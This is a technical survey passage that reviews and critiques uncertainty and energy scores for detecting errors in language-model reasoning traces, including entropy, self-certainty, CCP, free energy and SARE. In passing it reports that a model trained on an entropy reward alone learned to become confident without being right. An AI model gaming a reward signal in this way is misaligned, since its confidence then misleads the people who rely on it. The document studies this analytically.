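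Self-certainty is the only one of the seven scores that rises with confidence. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) defines it as the divergence of the model's distribution from a uniform one, in which every token is equally likely. Because the formula gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, the least likely tokens have a large influence. If the three alternatives to "350" had probabilities of 0.0298, 0.0001 and 0.0001 instead of 0.01 each, self-certainty at that position would rise from 2.08 to 4.10. The surprisal would not change, and the entropy would fall only from 0.17 to 0.14.

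Kang and colleagues compared self-certainty with perplexity on 64 solutions to each of a set of competition problems. Correct solutions had higher self-certainty on average. Perplexity hardly separated correct from incorrect solutions, and it favoured responses that never gave an answer. In one of their examples, a solution to a quadratic equation has an error in its first step but none in the calculations that follow. Its later steps had lower self-certainty than the matching steps of a correct solution, whereas perplexity was similar for both. This helps when choosing between whole solutions but makes the error harder to find, because low self-certainty spreads to steps that are locally valid.

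### Doubt about wording and doubt about content

Suppose one model writes "17 × 6 = 112", with token probabilities of 0.90, 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.95. Another writes "Six seventeens come to 102", with token probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.95 and 0.90. The second step is correct, but its mean surprisal is 1.41, compared with 0.04 for the incorrect step.

Most of the gap comes from the words "Six seventeens come", which are oddly phrased but don't affect the result. A score that used only the numbers would remove this part. It would still rate the wrong step as more certain, with a surprisal of 0.05 for "112" against 0.11 for "102", because the first model gives the wrong number a high probability.

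*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty in a model's choice of the next word: what kind of claim to make (a person's year of graduation or their field of study), which words to use ("art" or "painting"), and what the claim should assert ("painting" or "sculpture"). Only the third affects whether the text is true, and the paper's score, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), is meant to capture that alone.

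To compute it, a program takes the ten most likely alternatives for a word and puts each in the word's place. An entailment model then compares each new text with the original. An alternative that entails the original has the same meaning, one that contradicts it is a rival claim of the same kind, and one that is neutral belongs to a different kind of claim and drops out. With $E$ for the alternatives that entail the original (including the word itself) and $C$ for those that contradict it,

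$$\mathrm{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{k \in E} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k \in E \cup C} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}.$$

Function words such as "the" get a value of 1. The uncertainty of a claim is 1 minus the product of its words' values.

In the invented example below, a model has written "The box holds twelve".

| Word after "The box holds" | Compared with "twelve" | Probability, case A | Probability, case B |
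|---|---|---|---|
| twelve | Same word | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 12 | Entails | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| ten | Contradicts | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| pencils | Neutral | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Surprisal is 1.20 and entropy is 1.19 in both cases, because the two distributions contain the same four probabilities. CCP is 0.94 (0.75/0.80) in case A and 0.44 (0.35/0.80) in case B. The model's uncertainty was mainly about how to write the number in case A and about the number's value in case B.

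Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies, where 6 to 29% of the claims were unsupported. Across four models writing in English, CCP had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.71 for finding these claims, against 0.54 to 0.64 for the plain probability of the claim. Taking the maximum entropy over a claim's tokens worked noticeably better than taking the mean. The entailment model added 3 to 8% to the running time.

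A related method takes less compute and needs no entailment model. In *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) group the vocabulary in advance by how similar the model's internal representations of the tokens are. They then add up the probabilities of all tokens in the same group, such as "TV" and "television". For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.80 on one set of factual questions and from 0.88 to 0.90 on another. The groups don't depend on context, which could be a problem in arithmetic. If "102" and "112" were in the same group, the method would treat them as the same answer.

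These results are for facts rather than reasoning steps, and I expect only part of the benefit to carry over. CCP discards uncertainty about what to say next. That is appropriate when the score is meant to estimate whether a claim is true, but in a derivation, uncertainty between two methods may be informative about the success probability. CCP also stays high when the model is confident in a mistake. If "112" is wrong but the model gives it a probability of 0.95 and "102" a probability of 0.04, and no other number is among the alternatives, CCP for "112" is 0.96.

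### How the scores change over a trace

Because the level of a score depends so much on wording, several studies measure how the score changes from step to step instead. Their results are hard to compare, partly because they don't all compute the same kind of entropy.

*Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* averages the token entropies within each step. *ETR* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computes a step's entropy at a single position, from the distribution over the next token after the step ends. *Think or Not?* (2025) stops the model after each step, prompts it for a final answer and computes the entropy over the candidate answers. The step's information gain is the drop in that entropy. This score reflects uncertainty about the answer rather than the wording, but it requires a list of candidate answers.

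*Entropy-based Exploration Conduction for Multi-step Reasoning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses changes in entropy and in its variance to decide whether a model should extend a line of reasoning, branch or stop. The paper's formula for a sentence's entropy normalises the logits of the sentence's tokens over the sentence, not over the vocabulary, so it measures how evenly the logits are spread across the sentence. If all the tokens had equal logits, the normalised entropy would be at its maximum of 1, even if the model had been nearly certain of every token.

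There are many ways to describe the curve of step values. The two invented traces below have the same five step entropies in different orders. The steady trace has 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, and the uneven one has 1.0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.2.

| Description | Steady trace | Uneven trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Total fall from first step to last | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Slope of the best-fitting line | −0.20 | −0.12 |
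| Linearity ($r^2$, the fit of that line) | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Variance after rescaling to run from 0 to 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Largest change between neighbouring steps | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The mean, the total fall and the variance ignore the order of the middle steps. Slope, linearity and the changes between neighbours do not.

### The uniform-information-density study

In linguistics, the uniform information density hypothesis holds that speakers spread information evenly to avoid overloading the listener. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* examines whether good reasoning traces also spread information evenly. It measures global uniformity by the rescaled variance in the table above, where a low variance means a uniform trace. It measures local uniformity by counting the changes between neighbouring steps that lie more than three standard deviations from the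 trace's average change, where a lower count means a smoother trace.

Three models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each wrote five traces per question. The study chose one of the five by a given rule and checked its final answer. These are the accuracies on the 30 AIME 2025 questions, averaged over three runs.

| Trace chosen | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
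|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all traces | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Lowest entropy | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Highest self-certainty | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Fewest jumps | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Most jumps | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Highest variance | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Lowest variance | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

The better traces were smooth from one step to the next but uneven overall, typically with high entropy early and low entropy near the end. For Qwen3-8B, picking the lowest-entropy trace did worse than picking one at random, and the gap grew with more traces to choose from. With ten traces per question, the lowest-entropy trace was correct 56% of the time, against an average of 68%.

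The evidence for the two uniformity measures is mixed. On a benchmark with only 30 problems, a single problem changes the accuracy of one run by more than three percentage points. On MinervaMath, which has 272 problems, accuracy stayed within two points of the average when choosing by either measure. On the HMMT competition problems, the Llama model did better with low variance (0.27) than with high variance (0.18), the opposite of the general pattern.

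The findings also depend on how the trace is divided. With traces split into windows of 2,048 tokens, those with the fewest and the most jumps had identical accuracy for every model and dataset. This is probably because of how a jump is defined. Among $n$ changes, none can lie more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations from their mean, so a trace needs at least 12 steps to contain a jump, and 12 windows would take more than 22,000 tokens. With traces split at words such as "But" and "Wait", the variance result for the Qwen-7B model on AIME reversed, with accuracy of 0.27 for high-variance traces and 0.43 for low-variance ones.

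Entropy is not "a direct measure of semantic progress, factual correctness, or logical soundness", according to an appendix to the study. High entropy can come from useful exploration or from confusion, and low entropy can come from a justified conclusion or from settling too early on a wrong one. In Qwen3-8B's traces, individual steps with unusually high entropy also showed no consistent difference between correct and incorrect traces, so the study relies on the shape of the whole entropy curve.

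### Uncertainty trace profiles

Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, train a classifier on the shape of the curve. They compute three quantities at every token. The first is the token entropy. The second is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the token written; it is highest when $p$ is 0.5. The third is the squared size of the gradient of $p$ with respect to the model's parameters, which estimates how much $p$ would vary if training had produced slightly different parameters.

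The method computes each quantity for both the next token and the model's final answer, which yields six curves per trace. It summarizes each curve by its mean over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter, plus its slope and $r^2$. These 30 numbers form the trace's profile. For each model and dataset, a separate classifier learns from labelled examples to predict from the profile whether the final answer is correct.

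The five models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, logistic regression on the profiles reached AUROCs from 0.727 to 0.807. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, they ranged from 0.519 to 0.799. Qwen 2.5 had the highest AUROC on GSM8K and the lowest on ProntoQA, so good results on one kind of reasoning are a poor guide to results on another.

Much simpler profiles did nearly as well in some cases. For Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K, the five features of next-token entropy alone scored 0.788, while self-certainty averaged over the trace scored 0.689 in the same setting. For Llama 3.1, self-certainty scored 0.491, which is chance level, and the full profile scored 0.783. The comparison somewhat favours the profiles because, unlike self-certainty, they are trained on labelled answers.

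The best AUROC on GSM8K using only the first 300 tokens of each trace was 0.801. The share of a trace that 300 tokens covers depends on the model. It would be roughly half to three quarters of an average GSM8K trace for a 14-billion-parameter model, based on Belkhiter and colleagues' counts.

Incorrect traces mostly had higher entropy throughout, and their entropy fell less over the course of the trace. Linearity was less consistently related to correctness. In Llama 3.1, entropy followed a straight line more closely in correct traces, while in the models trained specifically for reasoning, incorrect traces were the more linear ones. A rule based on linearity that worked for one model could therefore favor incorrect traces in another.

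### Predicting the answer is not locating the error

The AUROC of 0.807 is for ranking whole traces by whether their final answers are right, so it doesn't measure how well wrong steps can be found. Each trace's profile has only one slope and one $r^2$, so using them to score steps would give every step in the trace the same score and a within-trace AUROC of 0.5. The test also counts a trace as a success if it reaches the right answer through a wrong step.

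These scores may predict correct answers partly because they reflect how hard the question is. In *Think or Not?*, a 32-billion-parameter model had lower entropy over the candidate answers, even before its first reasoning step, on questions it went on to answer correctly. A classifier that compares traces from different questions can therefore perform considerably better by recognising hard questions. Choosing among several traces for one question, as in the uniform-information-density study, avoids this problem but still tests only the final answer.

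Grünefeld and colleagues give an example in which the uncertainty signal rises where the model makes its error. Qwen 3 is asked how much more likely one outcome of rolling a die is than another. It computes both probabilities correctly, 50% and 25%, but then reports their ratio, 200%, instead of their difference, 25%. In the sentence where it chooses the ratio, the signal rises to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding 200 tokens.

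That looks like a successful detection, but the trace has several other peaks, and the largest are at its opening and at the "Final Answer" heading. Someone who checked the highest peak first would therefore look at a heading instead of the error. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that the earlier peaks may also be relevant to the error, which is possible, but one trace isn't enough to establish it. Measuring how often such peaks mark wrong steps requires comparing them with step labels.

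### Entropy trends as training rewards

Two projects use reinforcement learning to train models to lower their entropy as they reason. In both, the model writes several traces per question and learns to favour those with higher rewards. A trace earns the reward for lower entropy only if its final answer is correct.

Xiong and colleagues start from the observation that traces with falling entropy tend to be shorter. Simply adding up the falls would depend only on the first and last values, since everything in between cancels. Their Entropy Trend Reward (ETR) therefore keeps a running total that fades slowly. If $\Delta_t$ is the fall in entropy at step $t$ of $T$, then

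$$S_t = \gamma S_{t-1} + \Delta_t, \qquad S_1 = 0, \qquad R = \sum_{t=2}^{T} S_t,$$

with $\gamma$ set to 0.9. Early falls count for more. In a trace of five steps, a single fall from 1.0 to 0.2 earns 2.75 if it comes at the second step and 0.80 if it comes at the last.

Across four benchmarks, ETR raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B from 58.1% to 68.0% and cut the average trace from 8,500 to 2,800 tokens. When Xiong and colleagues removed the reward for correct answers and kept the one for entropy, traces on MATH500 shrank to 700 tokens and accuracy fell to 78.6%, below the original model's 85.0%. Accuracy on the AIME problems fell from 43.3% to 23.3%, so the model could evidently learn to become certain quickly without being right.

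*ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model during training for each fall in entropy from one token to the next. The reward is the sum of the falls, ignoring any rises, divided by the logarithm of the trace's length. A second phase of training then rewards correct traces that are shorter than others for the same question. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 63.0% to 68.4%, with 20% fewer tokens. Those figures are for the best of four training runs, and the mean accuracy over the four was 66.1%. Training on correct answers alone gave 64.2%.

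Jiang and colleagues interpret a fall in entropy as the point where the model commits to something, not as evidence that the step is correct. They rely on the check of the final answer to keep the reward from reinforcing commitments that end in a wrong answer.

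## Scores called energy

Researchers call several other scores energy. Most use either the logits or the hidden states (the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the network), both of which the network computes before any probabilities. The name comes from physics, where a system is more likely to be in a low-energy state than a high-energy one. Otherwise the definitions have little in common. For some of these scores a high value suggests an error, and for others a low value does.

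| Quantity called energy | What it uses | Value that suggests an error |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy | Logits of every token in the vocabulary | High |
| Semantic Energy | Logits of the tokens written, in several samples | High |
| CoT-Kinetics energy | Hidden states averaged over a whole trace, and entropy | Low |
| Step-Aware Reasoning Energy | Hidden states of the tokens in one step | Low, at some steps |
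| Learned energy | Output of a model trained on right and wrong answers | High |

### Free energy from logits

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. In physics, the same formula gives the probability of a state from the negative of its energy. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, therefore treated the negative logits of an image classifier as energies. If $z(v)$ is the logit of class $v$, the free energy of the image is

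$$F = -T\log\sum_v e^{z(v)/T},$$

where $T$ is a temperature, usually 1. The largest logits dominate the sum, so free energy is low when at least one logit is large.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used free energy to recognise images unlike those in a classifier's training data. In their example, a classifier of everyday objects is almost equally confident about a familiar picture (1.0) and a photograph of a house number (0.99), which belongs to none of its classes. The free energies are further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. They set a threshold for each score that accepted 95% of familiar images, then tested it on six sets of unfamiliar ones. On average, the confidence threshold wrongly accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images and the free energy threshold 33%. Using free energy instead of confidence raised average AUROC only from 0.909 to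 0.919, and lowered it slightly on the house numbers.

For a language model, the input is the text so far and the classes are the tokens of the vocabulary. A step of $n$ tokens has $n$ free energies, and the obvious score for the step is their average. But the free energy at a position doesn't depend on which token the model writes there. Suppose a step ends with "17 × 24 = 418" and the number is a single token. The average free energy of the step is the same as it would have been with the correct number, 408, and the mistake can affect only the free energy of later steps. Token entropy has the same limitation, but surprisal does depend on the token written.

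### What a shift in the logits can mean

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, and each token's logit is 10 higher at one position than at another.

| Logits | Probabilities | Surprisal of the first token | Token entropy | Free energy at $T = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.83 | −2.41 |
| 12, 11, 10 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.83 | −12.41 |

Adding 10 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The model therefore makes the same predictions at both positions, and only the free energy differs.

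This difference may not mean anything. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the surprisal of the correct token, which is the same in both rows. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) shows that shifting all the logits by the same amount changes neither this loss nor its gradient, so the loss alone wouldn't reveal such a drift.

Grathwohl and colleagues gave the shift a meaning by adding a second term to the loss, for how likely the image itself was. Even then, the model's top class probability detected unfamiliar images better than free energy did. Its AUROC on four test sets ranged from 0.75 to 0.89, compared with 0.65 to 0.75 for free energy.

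Liu and colleagues omit such a term from their basic method, arguing that ordinary training already lowers the free energy of familiar data. This is partly right. If the first token in the table is correct, a gradient step of size 1 on the logits raises the first token's logit by 0.33 and lowers the other two by 0.24 and 0.09. The free energy in the first row falls from −2.41 to −2.59. But the three changes add up to zero, and the second row's logits change by the same amounts, so its free energy falls to −12.59 and the gap between the rows stays at 10.

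Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), whose method in *Semantic Energy* depends on the size of the logits, concede that logits are not strictly energies, because cross-entropy does not fix their scale. (More exactly, it does not fix a shift, meaning the same constant added to every logit. Changing the scale does change the probabilities, and doubling the logits 2, 1 and 0 would raise the top one from 0.67 to 0.87.) They argue that logits still behave like energies in practice, because the network's initialisation and the regularisation during training constrain them.

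The meaning of a free-energy score can depend on the training recipe, and some recipes remove much of what the score is supposed to measure. Developers sometimes add a penalty called z-loss, which is proportional to $\log^2 Z$, with $Z = \sum_v e^{z(v)}$. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) shows that this penalty is smallest when $Z = 1$. Free energy at $T = 1$ is $-\log Z$, so z-loss pushes it towards zero everywhere.

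Another remedy for drifting logits works on the output embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network multiplies with a hidden state to get each token's logit. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes a method called μ-centering, which subtracts the average output embedding from all of them after each training step, so that the mean logit is always zero. This matters here because of how free energy relates to self-certainty, one of the probability scores in the previous section. If $\bar z$ is the mean logit and $V$ the size of the vocabulary, then at $T = 1$

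$$\text{self-certainty} = -F - \bar z - \log V.$$

For the two rows of the table, this gives 2.41 − 1 − 1.10 = 0.31 and 12.41 − 11 − 1.10 = 0.31. When the mean logit is zero, free energy ranks positions in the same order as self-certainty and adds no information beyond the probabilities.

One could also center the output embeddings of a finished model, which would change its free energies but not the probability it assigns to any text. Comparing how well free energy detects errors before and after centering would directly test whether the shift carries useful information.

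Existing results on reasoning are mixed. *D²HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) included free energy as a baseline, averaged over the tokens of a response with $T = 0.7$. These are free energy's AUROCs for finding responses with wrong answers, next to those of mean token entropy. TheoremQA is a set of university-level questions that require theorems.

| Model | GSM8K, free energy | GSM8K, entropy | TheoremQA, free energy | TheoremQA, entropy |
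|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

For the two models trained to write long reasoning, free energy did worse than entropy on both datasets. The value of 0.42 means that wrong responses tended to have lower free energy than right ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts. But on two tests of general knowledge and reading comprehension, free energy beat entropy in seven of eight comparisons. This difference would make sense if free energy mainly reflected how familiar the material was, since a model can make an arithmetic mistake on a familiar kind of problem.

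Some scores called free energy do not depend on the shift. In *HalluField*, Vu, Tran and colleagues (2025) define the free energy of a response as its summed surprisal, the sum of $-\log p$ over its tokens. Their method adds a comparison across sampling temperatures. They expect the combined energy and entropy of a correct response to change a lot when the temperature rises, and those of a wrong response, which are already high, to change little.

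### Semantic Energy

Ma and colleagues use the logit of the token the model wrote instead of the sum over the vocabulary. At $T = 1$ its negative is the free energy plus the surprisal,

$$-z(y_i) = F_i + s_i.$$

Unlike free energy alone, this distinguishes between writing 408 and 418. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) ranks scientific hypotheses by raw logits rather than probabilities, on the grounds that normalising over the whole vocabulary may compress or distort the signal that separates a well-supported continuation from a merely fluent one.

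Semantic Energy is meant to repair a weakness of semantic entropy, which samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. If every sample gives the same wrong answer, there is only one group and the entropy is zero, as if the answer were certain. Semantic Energy keeps the sampling and grouping but gives each group an energy. With $n$ samples, of which sample $j$ has $T_j$ tokens $y_{j,i}$, the energy of group $C$ is

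$$U(C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in C}\frac{1}{T_j}\sum_{i=1}^{T_j} -z(y_{j,i}).$$

Every answer in the group receives this value, and a lower value means a more reliable answer.

Dividing by the total number of samples, rather than the number in the group, is meant to reward large groups, but whether it does depends on the shift in the logits. Suppose a model answers the pencils problem five times, giving 375 four times and 325 once, and the average logit is 20 in every sample. The energies are −16 for the group of four and −4 for the single sample, so the majority answer looks more reliable. If every logit were lower by 30, the probabilities would be the same, but the energies would be 8 and 2, and the single sample would look more reliable.

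Ma and colleagues justify the score by arguing that softmax should divide by a sum of exponentials over everything that could come next in the real world, not just over the model's vocabulary. Nobody can compute that larger sum, so they assume it is the same at every position, which means only the written token's logit varies. If the model's sum were also constant, the energy would equal surprisal plus a constant. Anything the logits add to surprisal therefore comes from changes in free energy between positions, which cross-entropy does not constrain.

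They tested the method on short factual questions in Chinese (Chinese SimpleQA) and English (TriviaQA). The last column below covers only the questions whose samples all had the same meaning. Semantic entropy is zero on all of these questions, so its AUROC is 0.5.

| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic Energy, all questions | Semantic Energy, one group only |
|---|---|---|---|
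| Qwen3-8B, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

The one-group questions are a problem for semantic entropy. For Qwen3-8B on Chinese SimpleQA, about 44% of these unanimous answers were wrong. Semantic Energy ranks them somewhat better than chance, but the experiments compared it only with semantic entropy. The mean surprisal of the same samples would also vary between one-group questions, so the results do not show that logits work better than probabilities.

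The results also concern whole answers. In one experiment Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, and Ma and colleagues discarded the reasoning and scored only the answer. To score a step, one would have to fix a prefix, sample several versions of the next step, cut them all by the same rule and group them by meaning. Different groups would not always be rival claims, since one continuation might check the last result while another moves on to the next calculation. One would also need the logits, because normalisation removes the shift from log-probabilities. Changes in free energy across a trace could also make some steps look doubtful for reasons unrelated to their content.

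### CoT-Kinetics

A network processes each token through a series of layers, and the token's hidden state changes at each one. Bi, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Kinetics*, compare this to a particle moving through a force field. They average the hidden states of all the reasoning tokens at each layer $i$, which gives one point $\bar q^i$ per layer. If $d^i = \bar q^i - \bar q^{i-1}$ is the move that brings the point to layer $i$, they measure how far the point moves and how sharply it turns by

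$$\tau^i = \lVert d^i\rVert, \qquad \kappa^i = \lVert d^i - d^{i-1}\rVert.$$

They divide both by the straight-line distance between the first and last points. The score is the sum of these values over the layers minus $\gamma H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the model's output and $\gamma$ is a weight chosen to put the two parts on a similar scale. A higher score is supposed to mean sounder reasoning.

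Because of the division, the movement terms measure how indirect the route is. Suppose there are three layers and each hidden state has only two numbers. A path from (0, 0) through (1.5, 0) to (3, 0) is straight, so its movement terms add up to 1 and its turning term is 0. If the path goes through (1.5, 2) instead, its length is 5 and its endpoints are still 3 apart, so its movement terms add up to 1.67. Its turning term is 1.33. Before subtracting entropy, the straight path scores 1 and the bent one scores 3. Bi and colleagues interpret a long route as progress and a turn as the model correcting itself, but the formula does not distinguish a correction from a mistake.

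On GSM8K, the score predicted correct final answers better than entropy did for all seven models. For example, AUROC was 0.763 for the score and 0.680 for entropy with a 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.613 and 0.606 with a 70-billion-parameter one. The score had almost no advantage on TheoremQA, where the largest difference among four models was 0.011. The balance between the score's parts also seems to matter. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the movement terms alone had an AUROC of 0.744 on GSM8K. Adding only the entropy term lowered this to 0.697, but adding both entropy and turning raised it to 0.763.

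Bi and colleagues motivate the score by pointing to traces that reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning. But the score covers a whole trace and has been compared only with final answers, like the uncertainty profiles in the previous section. The results therefore don't show that it can detect or locate a flawed step. Averaging over one step's tokens would give a score for that step, but the published results don't cover that version.

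### Step-Aware Reasoning Energy

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Does It Think?*, do compute an energy for each step. Their Step-Aware Reasoning Energy (SARE) measures how much the relationships among a step's tokens change from one layer to the next. For step $t$ at layer $l$, they subtract the average hidden state from each token's hidden state and build a matrix $\tilde G_t^{(l)}$ of the inner products between all pairs of tokens. The change between neighbouring layers, and the energy of the step in a network of $L$ layers, are

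$$D_t^{(l)} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{tr}\left(\tilde G_t^{(l)}\tilde G_t^{(l+1)}\right)}{\lVert\tilde G_t^{(l)}\rVert_F\,\lVert\tilde G_t^{(l+1)}\rVert_F}, \qquad E_t = \sum_{l=1}^{L-1} D_t^{(l)}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two matrices, and the denominator removes the effect of their overall size. The fraction, called centered kernel alignment, is 1 when the pattern of relationships is the same at both layers and 0 when the patterns have nothing in common.

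In the following invented step, there are three tokens and each hidden state is a single number.

| Layer | Token A | Token B | Token C | Change from the layer before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 |

The second layer doubles every distance, which leaves the pattern unchanged. The third layer moves C between A and B, which changes the pattern, and the energy of the step is 0.75.

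A two-token step, such as "Wait" followed by a comma, therefore has zero energy in every network, whatever the model is doing. Two tokens have only one distance between them, and changing it leaves the pattern the same. Wei and colleagues mostly avoid such steps by asking the model for numbered steps, each on a single line. Anyone who cuts traces at marker words or punctuation would have to set a minimum step length.

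Wei and colleagues interpret the energy as effort. The model is supposedly working on a step if the relationships among the step's tokens keep changing through many layers, and doing something routine if they settle early. Effort is different from uncertainty, because a model could put a lot of effort into a step and end up certain of it, or make a mistake with little effort.

Wei and colleagues sorted steps into seven clusters and compared traces with right and wrong final answers within each cluster to see where they differed. Wrong traces tended to have lower energy in some clusters, especially those with final checks and conclusions. For Llama-3.2-3B, right and wrong traces overlapped in the early clusters and separated only in later ones. Wei and colleagues stress that this is a correlation and that low energy does not necessarily precede the failure or contribute to it.

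A single threshold for low energy would not work, because the normal level depends on the kind of step and the model. Energies ran from about 2 to 7 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 10 to 27.5 in Gemma-3-4B. The final cluster often had the highest energy in those two models but consistently the lowest in Phi-4-mini, where a fixed threshold would flag many ordinary conclusions. Steps may also be clustered partly by their position in the trace as well as their meaning, because the method represents each step by a matrix that accumulates over all the steps so far.

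### SARE compared with its base rates

Wei and colleagues then used the step energies to predict which traces had wrong final answers. They summarised each trace with 12 numbers, seven about its energies and five about its sequence of clusters, and added its length in tokens. They trained a logistic regression on 70% of the traces, used another 10% to choose the threshold with the highest F1, and tested on the remaining 20%. Most datasets had 800 traces per model, which left 160 for testing.

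A method that can't tell wrong traces from correct ones can still have a high F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If a share $w$ of the traces is wrong, calling every trace wrong gives a precision of $w$ and a recall of 1, so F1 is $2w/(1+w)$. The table applies this formula to some of the reported results.

| Model and dataset | Share of wrong traces | F1 of calling every trace wrong | F1 of SARE with length | F1 of length alone |
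|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 44.9% | 0.620 | 0.621 | 0.617 |
| Gemma-3-4B, MATH | 50.9% | 0.675 | 0.746 | 0.691 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HotpotQA | 82.9% | 0.907 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Phi-4-mini, MuSiQue | 95.0% | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.968 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, StrategyQA | 40.9% | 0.581 | 0.491 | 0.580 |

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, SARE and all five baselines have an F1 of 0.900 for Llama-3.2-3B. The identical scores suggest that tuning set each method's threshold so that it flagged nearly every trace as wrong. Calling every trace wrong would have scored slightly higher. SARE's F1 is within 0.02 of that rule's F1 in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions are Gemma on MATH, where SARE is clearly better, and Llama on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, where SARE is clearly worse.

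SARE does better on PR-AUC, because this metric measures the ranking without depending on a threshold. For Phi-4-mini on GSM8K, SARE had a PR-AUC of 0.644, compared with 0.395 for length and a base rate of 0.449. SARE's PR-AUC was above the base rate in 17 of the 18 combinations, though often only slightly. The energies and cluster sequences therefore probably contain some information about whether a trace will fail.

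The size of SARE's advantage over the other scores is less certain. Length (0.395), mean log-probability (0.380) and negative entropy (0.333) are all below the base rate. These scores may do worse than chance simply because they were ranked in the wrong direction. Wei and colleagues define the probability scores so that higher values mean more confidence, so using them unchanged to find wrong traces would rank the most confident traces first. SARE can't have this problem, because its logistic regression learns the direction from labels.

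A more obvious fault appears in the StrategyQA results, where four probability scores have both an F1 and a PR-AUC of 0.000 for all three models. Wei and colleagues say the F1 is zero because output confidence is limited on true-or-false questions, which makes the tuned threshold call every trace correct. But tuning for F1 should never choose that threshold when calling every trace wrong would give an F1 between 0.47 and 0.58. A PR-AUC of zero is also impossible at these base rates, because even the worst ranking, with every correct trace ahead of every wrong one, would give about 0.17 to 0.24. The zeros more likely come from a missing or failed calculation, so they are not evidence in favour of SARE.

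All of these tests rely on whether the final answer is correct. Wei and colleagues score each step but do not compare the scores with step labels, so it is still unknown whether low energy marks the wrong step.

### Learned energies and constraint penalties

Energy can also be the output of a separate model that learns to give good answers low values. Manchingal, Kalia and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Energy-Based Models for Uncertainty-Aware Structured LLM Reasoning*, combine such a model with explicit rules. The energy of a candidate answer $y$ to a problem $x$ is

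$$E(x,y) = \mu_{\text{quality}}(x,y) + \lambda\,E_{\text{constraint}}(x,y).$$

The first term is the average output of five small scoring models that share most of their parameters. The second is a weighted sum of penalties that a program computes from the answer. Each penalty is zero if the answer satisfies the corresponding rule, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalties count. Suppose one travel plan has a quality energy of −1.0 but exceeds the budget, with a penalty of 0.8, and another has a quality energy of −0.5 and breaks no rules. With $\lambda = 2$, the energies are 0.6 and −0.5, so the method chooses the second plan.

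The scoring models learn from pairs of a correct answer $y^+$ and an incorrect one $y^-$ to the same problem, with the loss $\log(1 + e^{E(y^+) - E(y^-)})$. The loss depends only on the difference between the two energies, so adding a constant to all the energies for one problem leaves it unchanged, as with logits. There is therefore good reason to use the energies to compare candidates for the same problem, but much less reason to compare them across problems.

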